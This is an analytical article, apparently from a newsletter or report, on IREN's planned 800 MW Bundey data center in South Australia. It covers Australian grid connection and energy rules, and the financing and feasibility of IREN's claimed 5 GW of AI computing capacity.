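IREN's *Bundey Data Center* page lists the site as 1,300 acres and "Planned". It also describes the campus as "connected to South Australia's grid", though it won't be connected before 2028. Baxtel lists expansions through 2033, so the site may not reach its full 800 MW until years after it first gets power.

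### A very large user on a small grid

South Australia's demand averages 1.3 GW and peaks at 3.3 GW, according to the South Australian Government's *Data Centre Strategy*. At full load, Bundey would add 24% to the peak and 62% to the average. Sweetwater is two and a half times as large, but it would add only about 2% to the Texas grid's peak.

South Australia expects to reach "net" 100% renewable electricity by 2027, meaning that its wind and solar farms will generate as much over a year as the state consumes. The state still burns gas and imports power on windless nights, and it exports its surplus when it is windy or sunny.

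Bundey would use about 7 terawatt-hours a year at full load. A wind farm produces roughly 35% of its maximum output on average, so developers would have to build about 2,300 MW of wind farms to generate that much electricity. The state had 1,799 MW of renewable projects under construction when it published the strategy. Developers were working on another 25,000 MW, though they won't build all of it.

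"No network upgrades" therefore means only that the wires can carry the power to Bundey. It does not cover where the power will come from.

### How a large user joins the national grid

The National Electricity Market (NEM) covers five eastern and southern states. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the market and balances supply and demand, but it doesn't own the lines. To connect to the grid, a developer applies to the company that owns them, which in South Australia is ElectraNet.

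The developer first sends an enquiry, then a full application with a computer model of its equipment. ElectraNet's engineers study the effect on the local network, and AEMO checks anything that could affect the security of the whole system. For many technical requirements, the rules set one level that the network company must accept and a lower one below which it must refuse. The two sides negotiate anything in between. They then sign the agreement, build the connection and test it.

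IREN has to buy electricity from a retailer or in the market, because ElectraNet doesn't sell it. IREN also does this in Texas but probably won't in Oklahoma.

The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), a separate body, writes the rules. These include access standards, the technical performance that a power plant or large user must show before it can connect (AEMC, 2026). In April 2024, AEMO asked for tighter standards. The AEMC gives expected growth in data centers and hydrogen plants as the main reason.

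In September 2016 a storm brought down transmission lines in South Australia, and the resulting voltage dips made nine wind farms cut their output by 456 MW within seconds. The extra flow needed to replace it overloaded the main line from Victoria, which disconnected, and the whole state lost power. If a voltage dip made all of Bundey switch to its batteries, the grid would suddenly have too much supply instead of too little, and the imbalance would be nearly twice as large.

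In March 2026 the AEMC published a draft rule, *Improving the NEM access standards*, to deal with this. ECD Online's *Why are large data centres facing new grid connection standards?* explains that data centers would have to stay connected through certain disturbances and return to normal power within a set time. The draft would raise the size at which a site counts as large from 5 to 30 MW, which would exempt small data centers but not one the size of Bundey. PV Tech's *Australia's AEMC proposes new standards to prevent data centre blackouts* reports that the AEMC also wants to stop network companies from applying the standards inconsistently, which can delay connections.

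The AEMC extended the deadline for its final decision to October 29 in a *Notice under National Electricity Law* (2026). IREN signed its agreement after the draft but before that date, so it may have to design its power supply to standards that were not final when it signed.

### Who has to bring the new power

On July 15, six weeks after IREN's announcement, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese proposed that large data centers become "net-generators". They would have to put as much power into the grid as they use, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). The plan would replace non-binding federal expectations.

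The country's energy ministers agreed the same month to make data centers offset their demand with new renewable and "firming" capacity. Firming capacity is supply that is available when the wind and sun aren't, such as batteries, gas plants or pumped hydro. Queensland and the Northern Territory dissented from the agreement, according to Greatest Good's *Three major data centre reforms announced*.

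Firming matters because a data center can match its yearly use with solar power and still draw heavily from the grid every evening. According to Energy-Storage.news' *Australia advances data centre energy policy on three fronts*, the AEMC advised ministers in August to require data centers to contract for firming alongside their renewable certificates. Larger data centers would also have to register in the market so that AEMO could see their demand in real time.

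Batteries to power the Bundey site through a single night look affordable. Running 800 MW for ten hours takes 8,000 megawatt-hours of batteries, which would cost $1.6 billion at an assumed $200 per kilowatt-hour. If computers use the same share of site power as at Childress, the campus would hold about 533 MW of them and cost $32 billion at the $60 million per IT megawatt in IREN's November example. The batteries would add 5% to that. They would not cover several still, cloudy days in a row, when IREN would probably depend on gas plants or imported electricity.

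Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Australia is preparing to impose its data centre energy rules* that on August 25 the federal government was preparing to legislate its plan over Queensland's objection, which raised constitutional questions. Two days later, commentators were already discussing Albanese's retreat. Noroozenijad (2026) argued in *Australia's backdown on data centres* that the retreat would let data centers run on coal and gas. South Australia closed its last coal plant in 2016, but some of the power it imports comes from coal.

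In September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) asked for comments on milder-sounding requirements. *Getting it right* (PM&C, 2026) would require large data centers to make "a positive contribution to Australia's energy transition" and impose no net costs on consumers. Critics saw a "massive loophole" in the paper, according to Hannam (2026).

Much of the argument is now about timing. Williamson (2026) reported in *Letting data centres build first, catch up on renewables later* that a regulator had suggested this order, which could add A$40 billion to power bills. IREN took about 14 months to build Horizon 1, while a wind farm usually takes several years from planning to operation. Bundey would almost certainly miss 2028 if it had to wait for a wind farm. Opening the data center first would mean other customers pay more until the wind farm opens, unless the data center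 compensates them. Making data centers pay for that increase seems fair, though regulators would have to estimate how much each one had raised prices.

The table gives the main proposals as they stood in late 2026.

| Proposal | Position | What it could mean at Bundey |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards for large users | Final decision due October 29 | Equipment that rides through short faults |
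| New supply to offset demand | Federal legislation due in 2027 | About 2,300 MW of wind farms, or the equivalent |
| Charges for network costs | Two requests before the AEMC | Little at first, more if the campus brings new lines forward |
| Cutoffs for data centers without enough firm power | Proposed in October | Firming contracts, or interruptions |
| South Australian data center law | In preparation | Conditions on energy, water and customers |

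The third row could affect IREN even though the company expects to need no network upgrades. The federal energy minister, Chris Bowen, wants data centers to pay for network costs they cause or accelerate. ElectraNet has proposed a major expansion of the network centered on Bundey, according to w.media's *IREN targets Bundey transmission hub for 800MW Australian data centre campus* (2026). If IREN uses up the spare capacity there, ElectraNet may need the expansion sooner, and IREN could have to pay part of the cost.

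Bowen also proposed the cutoffs in the fourth row, as Hannam (2026) reported in *Data centres without sufficient firm power could be switched off*. With backup generators, IREN could keep running through a cutoff of some hours, but repeated cutoffs would be harder to explain to a customer that pays for every hour.

The state is more welcoming. It treats data centers as essential infrastructure, so they can get faster approval if they meet energy and water requirements at the start. Its Coordinator General can take over decisions from other agencies, change deadlines and acquire land. In return, the state wants new, firmed electricity supply to match new demand, and computing for South Australians "on favourable terms".

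### The case for serving Asia from South Australia

IREN gives three main reasons for choosing Bundey: abundant clean energy, undersea cables to Singapore, Indonesia, South Korea and Japan, and a helpful state government. Greater SA's *Major AI Development Proposed for South Australia's Mid North*, a local report, also cites the flat land and existing electrical and fiber connections.

Like Sweetwater, the site is in dry, thinly populated country with strong sun and wind, far from the cities that use most of the power. Both sites also benefit from transmission lines that others had their own reasons to build. The Bundey substation is part of a new 900-kilometer link between South Australia and New South Wales, which is designed to carry 800 MW, the same amount of power planned for IREN's campus.

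IREN's planned site is outside the areas where most Australian data centers are located. *Getting the balance right* (2025), a summary of research for CEFC, a government-owned green investor, found that the country's data centers were increasingly concentrated around Sydney and Melbourne. There they are close to their customers but compete with everyone else in the city for grid capacity.

Bundey is much farther from its likely customers than Badajoz is from northern Europe. Adelaide is about 5,400 kilometers from Singapore and 7,900 from Tokyo in a straight line. If the cables are 50% longer than that, a signal takes about 80 milliseconds to travel to Singapore and back, and about 120 to Tokyo and back. A chatbot's users would still hardly notice the delay. An AI agent that queried a database in Singapore 50 times in a row would lose four seconds, which is tolerable in a task that takes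 several minutes.

For training, the distance mainly affects the delivery of the data. The training text for a large language model might total 60 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can move in about an hour and 20 minutes, and the training run then lasts weeks.

But that argument applies to every other remote site too. A company in Tokyo that can train a model in South Australia can also train it in Texas, where IREN already has a live substation. Bundey has a real advantage only for work that needs a fairly quick response in Asia, or for customers that want their data in Australia. The Australian government may be one such customer, and Roberts cited the state's own growing need for computing.

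Copyright law weakens the case for training AI models at Bundey. In the United States, AI companies can argue that copying text to train a model is fair use. Australia has no equivalent general exception, and Gilbert + Tobin note that the government has signaled that creators should keep control over the use of their work in training. A company that copies its training data to Bundey could expose itself to Australian law. Training tolerates the site's distance better than running a finished model does, but it probably carries more legal risk.

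The state also wants to ensure that the "end-customers align with the national interest". This is unlikely to exclude a Japanese bank or an American AI company, but it could exclude some other buyers in Asia.

### Why Texas is still easier

Wholesale electricity has generally cost more in South Australia than in West Texas. Each extra $10 per megawatt-hour would cost a full campus at Bundey $70 million a year. The campus would earn about $10.7 billion a year at the $20 million per IT megawatt in IREN's recent contracts, so even paying $30 more per megawatt-hour would take only 2% of revenue. Construction costs matter more. If building in rural South Australia cost 30% more than in Texas, it would add about 10%, or $3.2 billion, to the cost of the whole project.

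IREN can absorb costs like these while computing is scarce, but would find it harder if computing prices fell. In Texas, it has already paid for much of what it would have to build from scratch at Bundey, including a workforce, suppliers who know its designs, and a working substation.

Texas lost some of its advantage in August, when ERCOT paused new connections. A site in a second country gives IREN some protection if the pause drags on, but the Australian rules are also unsettled. A lender considering Bundey in late 2026 could not know how much new generation IREN would have to pay for, or when.

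### Rival projects and a second IREN site

Developers have proposed several other large campuses in Australia. One of them, the Anthropic-backed Western Downs Digital Park in Queensland, cleared a federal check on November 25 but still needed the local council's approval, Sean reported in *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next* (2026). Backing from an AI company greatly helps a project that needs to borrow, and IREN has announced nothing similar for Bundey.

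Queensland resisted the federal energy rules but later ordered a 60-day freeze on plans for what would be Australia's biggest data center, which may be Western Downs. Stafford (2026), in *State orders 60-day freeze on huge data centre plans amid community backlash*, reported on December 1 that the state wanted more time to assess the impact.

In New South Wales, residents of Kurri Kurri have objected to a 540 MW data center on the site of an old aluminum smelter. According to NBN News' *Kurri residents voice concerns over data centre* (2026), their main complaint is its power source, which the company behind the project expects to stop being an issue in just over three years. Bundey should avoid a similar dispute over power if IREN waits for its grid connection before opening the site.

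IREN also has plans in New South Wales. In October it proposed Redbank, a 900 MW campus near Wagga Wagga, at the other end of the new line from Bundey, but it had not secured the power. Redbank would use roughly as much electricity as the Tomago aluminum smelter, the state's largest user. Hannam (2026) reported in *Hefty network fees discussed* that the campus would also face stiff competition, because some of the data centers under discussion in the state are among the largest in the world. A state bill would let the energy minister control who gets access to the grid and make data centers contribute to its cost.

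### Local reaction

Bundey has no official residents, and the local mayor was "ecstatic" about the campus, according to Capital Brief's *How IREN found a home for its latest data centre*. The council's chief executive, David Stevenson, also welcomed the project, and the state premier, Peter Malinauskas, gave IREN a quote for its press release. IREN had been advertising on Adelaide's trams for at least two months before the announcement.

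People elsewhere in the state were less enthusiastic. InDaily's *Fear developing in a vacuum* (2026) reported that an online petition to keep AI data centers out of South Australia followed IREN's announcement and collected 4,388 signatures in under two weeks. The petition raised concerns about drought and access to water. The campus would be in the Goyder council area, named after the surveyor who mapped the limit of reliable rainfall for crops in 1865. Bundey is close to that line. IREN's announcement gave no figure for the campus's water use.

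The petition also reflects plans by Firmus, another AI data center company, which wants to build on two sites in the state and expects at least 400 direct full-time jobs at each. IREN expects more than 500 jobs during construction and over 200 afterward. The state's strategy assumes 200 to 300 permanent jobs for a 1 GW data center, so IREN's figure for permanent jobs is plausible. But it is about twice the number IREN expects at Kiowa, for a site with half the power, and the two estimates may count contractors differently.

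IREN would have to start construction by about October 2027 to open a first building by the end of 2028, assuming it builds at the pace of Horizon 1. That leaves it less than a year to obtain the approvals, meet the conditions in its agreement and find out what the federal law will require.

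## What it would take to fill 5 GW

In early December 2026, IREN was using about 125 MW, or 2.5%, of the 5,000 MW it calls secured to run AI computers that it rents out. Filling the rest would take about as much electricity each year as New Zealand generates and, at recent prices, would cost $150–200 billion. The stock market valued IREN at about $9 billion in November.

### The 5 GW, site by site

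The table counts gross megawatts. "Rented" means that a customer has signed for the computers, whether or not they are running yet.

| Site | Secured | Energized | In AI service | Under construction | Rented |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| British Columbia | 160 | 160 | 50 | 110 | 130 |
| Childress | 750 | 750 | 75 | 675 | 410 |
| Sweetwater | 2,000 | 1,400 | 0 | 300 | None announced |
| Kiowa | 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None announced |
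| Spain | 490 | 9 at most | 0 | 0 | None announced |
| **The 5 GW** | **5,000** | **about 2,310** | **125** | **1,085** | **about 540** |
| Bundey, Australia | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None announced |
| **With Australia** | **5,800** | **about 2,310** | **125** | **1,085** | **about 540** |

The 125 MW consists of Horizon 1 and the whole of Prince George, where technicians were still installing some liquid-cooled GPUs in the fall.

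IREN's target for 2026 was 480 MW, made up of Prince George, Mackenzie, the four Horizon buildings for Microsoft and the first 50 MW of refitted halls at Childress. *IREN Limited Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call* puts another 730 MW under construction in May, all in British Columbia and Texas, which brings the 2027 target to 1,210 MW. The "in AI service" and "under construction" columns also add up to 1,210 MW.

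IREN uses "under construction" broadly. In May, the term probably included halls at Childress that were still mining Bitcoin. According to 金融界's report on the November results, IREN had 0.8 GW of IT capacity under construction, and the first 0.3 GW was in the final stage. It had the money and had ordered GPUs for another 0.3 GW. It hadn't announced a GPU order for the remaining 0.2 GW or so of the 2027 plan.

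The figures for rented capacity are estimates. Microsoft has 300 MW and Nvidia 60 MW. The other 180 MW is the air-cooled capacity planned for 2026, counted as rented because IREN described that year's capacity as "largely sold out" in August. The value of the contracts roughly supports this figure. Customers other than Microsoft and Nvidia have signed for $7.2 billion, which would rent 120 MW of IT capacity, or 180 MW gross, for three years at $20 million a year per IT megawatt. IREN has signed more contracts since August, so it may also have rented out some of its 2027 capacity.

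### Is it a pipeline?

Daniel Roberts told investors in May that the 5 GW was "not a pipeline number or an aspiration". This is partly true of grid access. About 2,310 MW, or 46%, has a live connection. Sweetwater 2 has a signed agreement for another 600 MW, although the Texas audit has left its place in the grid study conditional. The 490 MW in Spain depends on access rights that can lapse if IREN doesn't build.

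The remaining 1,600 MW, almost a third of the total, is at Kiowa, where IREN has announced completed grid studies but no signed agreement. In February its commercial chief, Kent Draper, still grouped Kiowa with Sweetwater and spoke of "firm deliverable capacity", according to StatementDog's transcript. Kiowa is the weakest part of Roberts's claim unless IREN has signed an agreement it hasn't announced.

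Roberts can fairly say that IREN keeps more speculative projects out of the 5 GW. The company has a separate pipeline of more than 35 GW of projects that don't yet have connection agreements, and it labels them speculative. That pipeline equals about 40% of the Texas grid's record peak demand, so IREN will presumably never build most of it.

Roberts's claim is wrong as a statement about data centers. The 2027 plan covers 24% of the 5 GW. The other 3,790 MW is 1,700 MW at Sweetwater plus everything at Kiowa and in Spain, and by early December IREN had announced no customer for any of it. IREN calls this a pipeline in its own press releases, as most companies would.

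Filling 5 GW would also take a long time. IREN plans to add 730 MW in the 2027 phase, far more than it has ever added in a year. At that pace, the remaining 3,790 MW would take a little over five more years, until early 2033. At twice that pace, IREN would finish in mid-2030. Both dates assume that IREN completes the 2027 phase on time, and it is already late with the 2026 phase.

### The electricity

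A site that draws 5 GW continuously for a year uses 43.8 terawatt-hours (TWh), enough for about 4 million average American homes and nearly four times South Australia's annual use. Actual consumption would be lower, for example 35 TWh at an average load of 80%. The AI computers that IREN has in service would use about 1.1 TWh a year at full load.

A connection agreement gives IREN the right to draw power from the grid at a given site, but it doesn't oblige anyone to build a power plant. To produce 43.8 TWh a year, developers would need about 5.5 GW of nuclear reactors running 90% of the time, or more than 14 GW of wind farms at an average output of 35%, plus storage or backup plants for when the wind is weak.

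The agreement also doesn't normally fix the price of the electricity. Every extra $10 per megawatt-hour would cost IREN $438 million a year at full load. That would be a serious risk for a Bitcoin miner. At an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, the electricity for one megawatt costs $438,000 a year. IREN's mines were earning about $1.15 million a year per megawatt in mid-2025, so electricity at that price would have taken 38% of their revenue.

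The same electricity would cost about 3% of AI revenue at the prices in IREN's latest contracts. An AI company can therefore outbid most other users of electricity, which is one reason households near its sites worry about their bills.

### A bill of $150–200 billion

IREN has not published a budget for the 5 GW, but its costs at Childress give a rough idea of the scale. The GPUs and related equipment for Microsoft cost about $5.8 billion, and StatementDog's summary of the February call lists the data centers at about $3 billion. The total is $8.8 billion for 300 MW gross, or about $29 million per megawatt.

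The $3 billion figure needs checking because the total depends on it. It works out to $15 million per IT megawatt, compared with about $20 million in Anthony Lewis's November example. The gap is plausible because the Horizon buildings predate the latest rise in prices. But a company that builds most of its capacity after 2027 should expect to pay closer to Lewis's figure, for the chips as well as the buildings.

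| Extrapolated to 5 GW gross | GPUs and equipment | Buildings | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At the cost of Horizons 1 to 4 | $97 billion | $50 billion | $147 billion |
| At the prices in Lewis's example | $133 billion | $67 billion | $200 billion |

These are extrapolations, and the real cost could fall outside the range. IREN can reuse its existing halls and substations, which lowers the cost of the buildings. But air-cooled GPUs raise the total cost. At Mackenzie, they cost $33 million per gross megawatt, excluding any spending on the hall.

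IREN has already paid for some of this. Its data center assets had a book value of about $6.6 billion in November, according to 金融界. That is 13% of the $50 billion in the first row and includes unfinished buildings.

The table also covers only the first set of chips. IREN designs its data centers to last more than 20 years, but it may want to replace the GPUs after about five. Replacing $97 billion of GPUs every five years would cost an average of about $19 billion a year. If IREN finished the last building in 2033, the GPUs it installed in 2026 would probably be due for replacement before then.

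### What IREN has to spend

At the end of September 2026, IREN had $5.8 billion in cash, some of it restricted to particular purposes. Its net debt (what it owed minus its cash) was $4.43 billion. It planned to spend another $15 billion by the end of June 2027, but had no committed funding for $6 billion of that.

At Lewis's prices, $15 billion pays for 375 MW gross, about half of the 730 MW in the 2027 phase. IREN will probably have to raise more for the second half of 2027, unless it paid for much of the equipment before October.

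IREN has more in signed contracts than in cash. Its backlog, the revenue that customers have signed for but IREN hasn't yet earned, reached $20.3 billion, EconoTimes reported. Microsoft accounts for $9.6 billion and Nvidia for $3.4 billion. IREN attributes two thirds of the backlog to investment-grade customers, and these two make up nearly all of that share.

The remaining $7.2 billion comes from AI developers, AI labs and companies that resell computing. The customers IREN named in August included the language model developer Cohere, the AI search company Perplexity and the robot maker Figure AI. Young companies like these may depend on investors to pay their computing bills, so they could all run short of money at once if investors lost interest in AI.

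IREN needs most of the $20.3 billion from its contracts for the computers it has already promised, so it can't put the whole sum toward the 5 GW. If direct costs take 14%, about $17.5 billion remains. The GPUs and equipment for Microsoft, Nvidia and Mackenzie cost $10.1 billion, which leaves $7.4 billion for all other equipment, interest, buildings and overheads. IREN has also collected part of the money in advance. The contracts can support their own projects but leave little for Kiowa or Badajoz.

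New sites will need many new contracts. At $22 million a year per IT megawatt, a full 5 GW would bring in $73 billion a year, the equivalent of 38 contracts the size of Microsoft's.

### How the Mackenzie loan and prepayments fit together

IREN usually signs a customer, collects part of the price in advance, and borrows most of the cost of the GPUs against the contract. Mackenzie is an example of this approach without a customer like Microsoft.

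Investment funds provided the $2.4 billion loan at a fixed 9.0%, according to Blue Owl Capital's *BLUE OWL MANAGED FUNDS LEAD $2.4 BILLION AI FACTORY FINANCING FOR IREN* (2026). Funds like these often lend on terms that banks avoid, at a higher interest rate. IREN reported in August that recent customers were prepaying 45–55% of the cost of their GPUs. A loan for 90% of that cost and a prepayment of 50% would together give IREN 140% of what the GPUs cost before it had delivered anything.

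The surplus isn't profit. Here is an example for Mackenzie, in millions of dollars. It assumes that customers prepay half the cost of the GPUs and get that money back as credits against later bills, and that IREN repays the loan in three equal yearly payments. It also uses IREN's estimate that its recent contracts recover the cost of the GPUs in two years. The actual terms may differ.

| Step | Amount |
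|---|---:|
| Loan | 2,400 |
| Customer prepayments | 1,333 |
| GPUs and equipment | −2,667 |
| **In hand at the start** | **1,066** |
| Three years of revenue after direct costs | 4,000 |
| Credits for the prepayments | −1,333 |
| Loan payments, including $444 million of interest | −2,844 |
| **Shortfall over the three years** | **−177** |
| **Left in the end for the hall, overheads and profit** | **889** |

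With the prepayments, IREN has about $1.1 billion to spend on buildings at the start, but it collects less later and can't quite cover the loan with cash from that project alone. Without them, it would end up with the same $889 million, but later. Prepayments are still very valuable to a company short of cash because they replace borrowing at 9% with interest-free money.

This method works well as long as IREN keeps signing customers. If IREN spends the early surplus from one project on a second and finds no customer for the second, it still owes the first customer computing time and must still repay its lenders. In August IREN listed its ability to match contracts, spending, power commitments and financing among its risks.

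### Convertible notes and new shares

Loans and prepayments go mainly toward GPUs. IREN has relied on its own cash to pay for buildings, land and substations before customers arrive. Much of that cash came from selling convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a set price. Lenders accept lower interest in return for the chance to profit if the shares rise.

Suppose an investor lends the company $1,000 through a convertible note, with the right to convert it into 20 shares at $50 each. If the share price reaches $100, the investor converts and gets shares worth $2,000, and the company never has to repay the $1,000. If the price falls to $12, the 20 shares are worth only $240, so the investor keeps the note and the company must repay the $1,000 when it matures, as with ordinary debt.

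IREN issued $2.3 billion of convertible notes in December 2025. Around the same time, according to StatementDog's transcript, it paid some holders of notes due in 2029 and 2030 to exchange them for shares, which reduced its debt but increased its share count. IREN has also used capped calls, options that offset some of this dilution up to a certain share price. Its shares have since fallen so far that it may have to repay or refinance more of its notes than it expected.

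IREN could also sell new shares. InTickers' *IREN Limited (IREN) Stock Analysis* listed 424 million shares on November 8 and valued the company at $9.2 billion. The table shows what would happen if IREN raised all of the missing $6 billion this way, ignoring the further fall in price that such a large sale would cause.

| Share price | Date of that price | New shares | Stake left to existing shareholders |
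|---:|---|---:|---:|
| $56.85 | May 7 | 106 million | 80% |
| $21.64 | November 6 | 277 million | 60% |
| $12.46 | November 24 | 482 million | 47% |

At the latest share price, IREN would have to issue more new shares than it now has outstanding. In May it could have raised the same amount by selling a fifth of the company. The fall in the share price has hurt the 5 GW plan more than the delays at Childress have, because it makes building before a customer has signed much more expensive.

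IREN has better ways to find the $6 billion. 金融界 reported that the company had paid cash for its data centers and hadn't pledged them to any lender. Borrowing 60% of their $6.6 billion book value would raise about $4 billion, and Lewis was already planning this kind of loan in February. Prepayments for 2027 capacity could supply much of the rest. The $6 billion gap looks manageable as long as computing stays scarce, but raising $150 billion the same way would require a great many new customers.

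### What $22 million per megawatt pays for

IREN often quotes its contract prices in dollars per megawatt. This is the amount customers pay each year to use the computers that run on one megawatt of IT capacity, not the price of the power itself.

In August, IREN was in active discussions at around $25 million. In November, it put a new five-year contract at about $22 million. 金融界 gave a range of $22–40 million for newer contracts, and the top figure came from a short contract signed after September. Customers usually pay more per year for a short contract because IREN has to find another customer sooner, and the GPUs will be older by then.

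The grid connection costs very little compared with the AI revenue from a site. At the Childress ratio, annual revenue of $22 million per IT megawatt is $14.7 million per gross megawatt, or about $1,670 for every megawatt-hour the site draws at full load. The electricity itself might cost $50 per megawatt-hour. IREN's one-time deposit at Sweetwater 1 came to about $8,400 per megawatt, which AI revenue at this price would match in about five hours. But IREN has to spend about $40 million on equipment and $20 million on a building for each IT megawatt before it can charge that much, so a megawatt of grid access is not itself worth $22 million a year.

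The price has to stay high for the 5 GW to make sense. With $60 million of upfront costs and about $3 million a year of direct costs, IREN needs roughly $15 million a year to recover its money within five years, before interest. The price would reach that level if it fell by just under a third from $22 million. Microsoft's price is well below that level, at $9.7 million.

### Owning the GPUs or leasing out the building

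Other former Bitcoin miners also had large grid connections, and they mostly chose colocation, leasing data center space and power to other companies. By early 2025, Core Scientific had leased about 590 MW of IT capacity to CoreWeave under 12-year leases worth about $10.2 billion in total. On November 3, 2025, the day IREN announced its Microsoft contract, Cipher announced a 15-year lease of 300 MW to Amazon's cloud business for about $5.5 billion.

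Microsoft is also renting 300 MW gross at Childress. The table compares the two deals over their first five years, in billions of dollars, assuming that Cipher measures its 300 MW the same way. The middle column is a hypothetical deal for the same capacity at IREN's November price, with Lewis's equipment costs and a five-year loan at 9% for 90% of the GPUs. Small differences are due to rounding.

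| | IREN and Microsoft | IREN at November 2026 prices | Cipher and Amazon |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Customer payments | 9.7 | 22.0 | 1.8 |
| Direct costs | −1.4 | −3.1 | Mostly paid by the tenant |
| GPUs and equipment | −5.8 | −8.0 | None |
| Interest on the GPU loan | −0.7 | −2.1 | None |
| **Left for the building, overheads and profit** | **1.8** | **8.9** | **1.8** |

Leasing looks to have been the better deal in November 2025. On these figures, IREN is getting about as much for its buildings from the Microsoft contract as it would have from a lease like Cipher's, but it had to buy $5.8 billion of equipment and take on construction and technical risks that a landlord avoids. When the Microsoft contract ends, Cipher will still have ten years of rent under contract, while IREN will have five-year-old GPUs and no contract for those buildings.

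At November 2026 prices, owning the GPUs is much more profitable than leasing out the buildings. IREN would have $8.9 billion left, more than twice the $4 billion that the buildings would cost at Lewis's price. Leases have probably become more expensive since Cipher's 2025 deal, so the comparison with that deal overstates the advantage of owning, but rents would have to rise almost fivefold for leasing to be as profitable. In February IREN told an analyst that it was still watching the colocation market but found AI cloud more attractive because it earned more per megawatt. Prices have risen since then, which supports that choice.

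The main difference between a landlord and IREN is who loses money when GPUs lose value. A landlord's tenant owns the chips, so the tenant takes the loss and still has to pay rent. At IREN, a customer with a five-year contract carries the risk for those five years, and IREN carries it afterward. In the middle column, if GPU rents halved after the fifth year, IREN would still earn about $1.6 billion a year on GPUs it had paid off, as long as they kept working. If GPU rents halved in the second year and the customer went bankrupt, IREN would earn the same $1.6 billion a year but owe about $1.9 billion a year in loan payments.

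A landlord is also at risk if its tenant goes bankrupt, because it would be left with an empty building and its own debt. It may depend on a single tenant more than IREN does. Leasing also takes a lot of borrowing. TeraWulf, another former miner, plans to raise $5 billion for data centers in Kentucky by selling high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because their ratings are below investment grade. The News International's *AI data center developer TeraWulf announces high-yield debt sale* (2026) connects the sale to expectations about Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Those lenders also depend on an AI company's future, even though TeraWulf won't have to buy the chips.

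IREN could still lease out some of its sites. To build and equip the 3,790 MW beyond its 2027 plan, it would need $111–152 billion at the prices used above. If it built only the data centers and let tenants bring their own computers, it would need $38–51 billion. IREN would give up most of the possible profit but be far more likely to raise the money. A large cloud company might also prefer a long lease at Kiowa or Sweetwater to renting IREN's GPUs.
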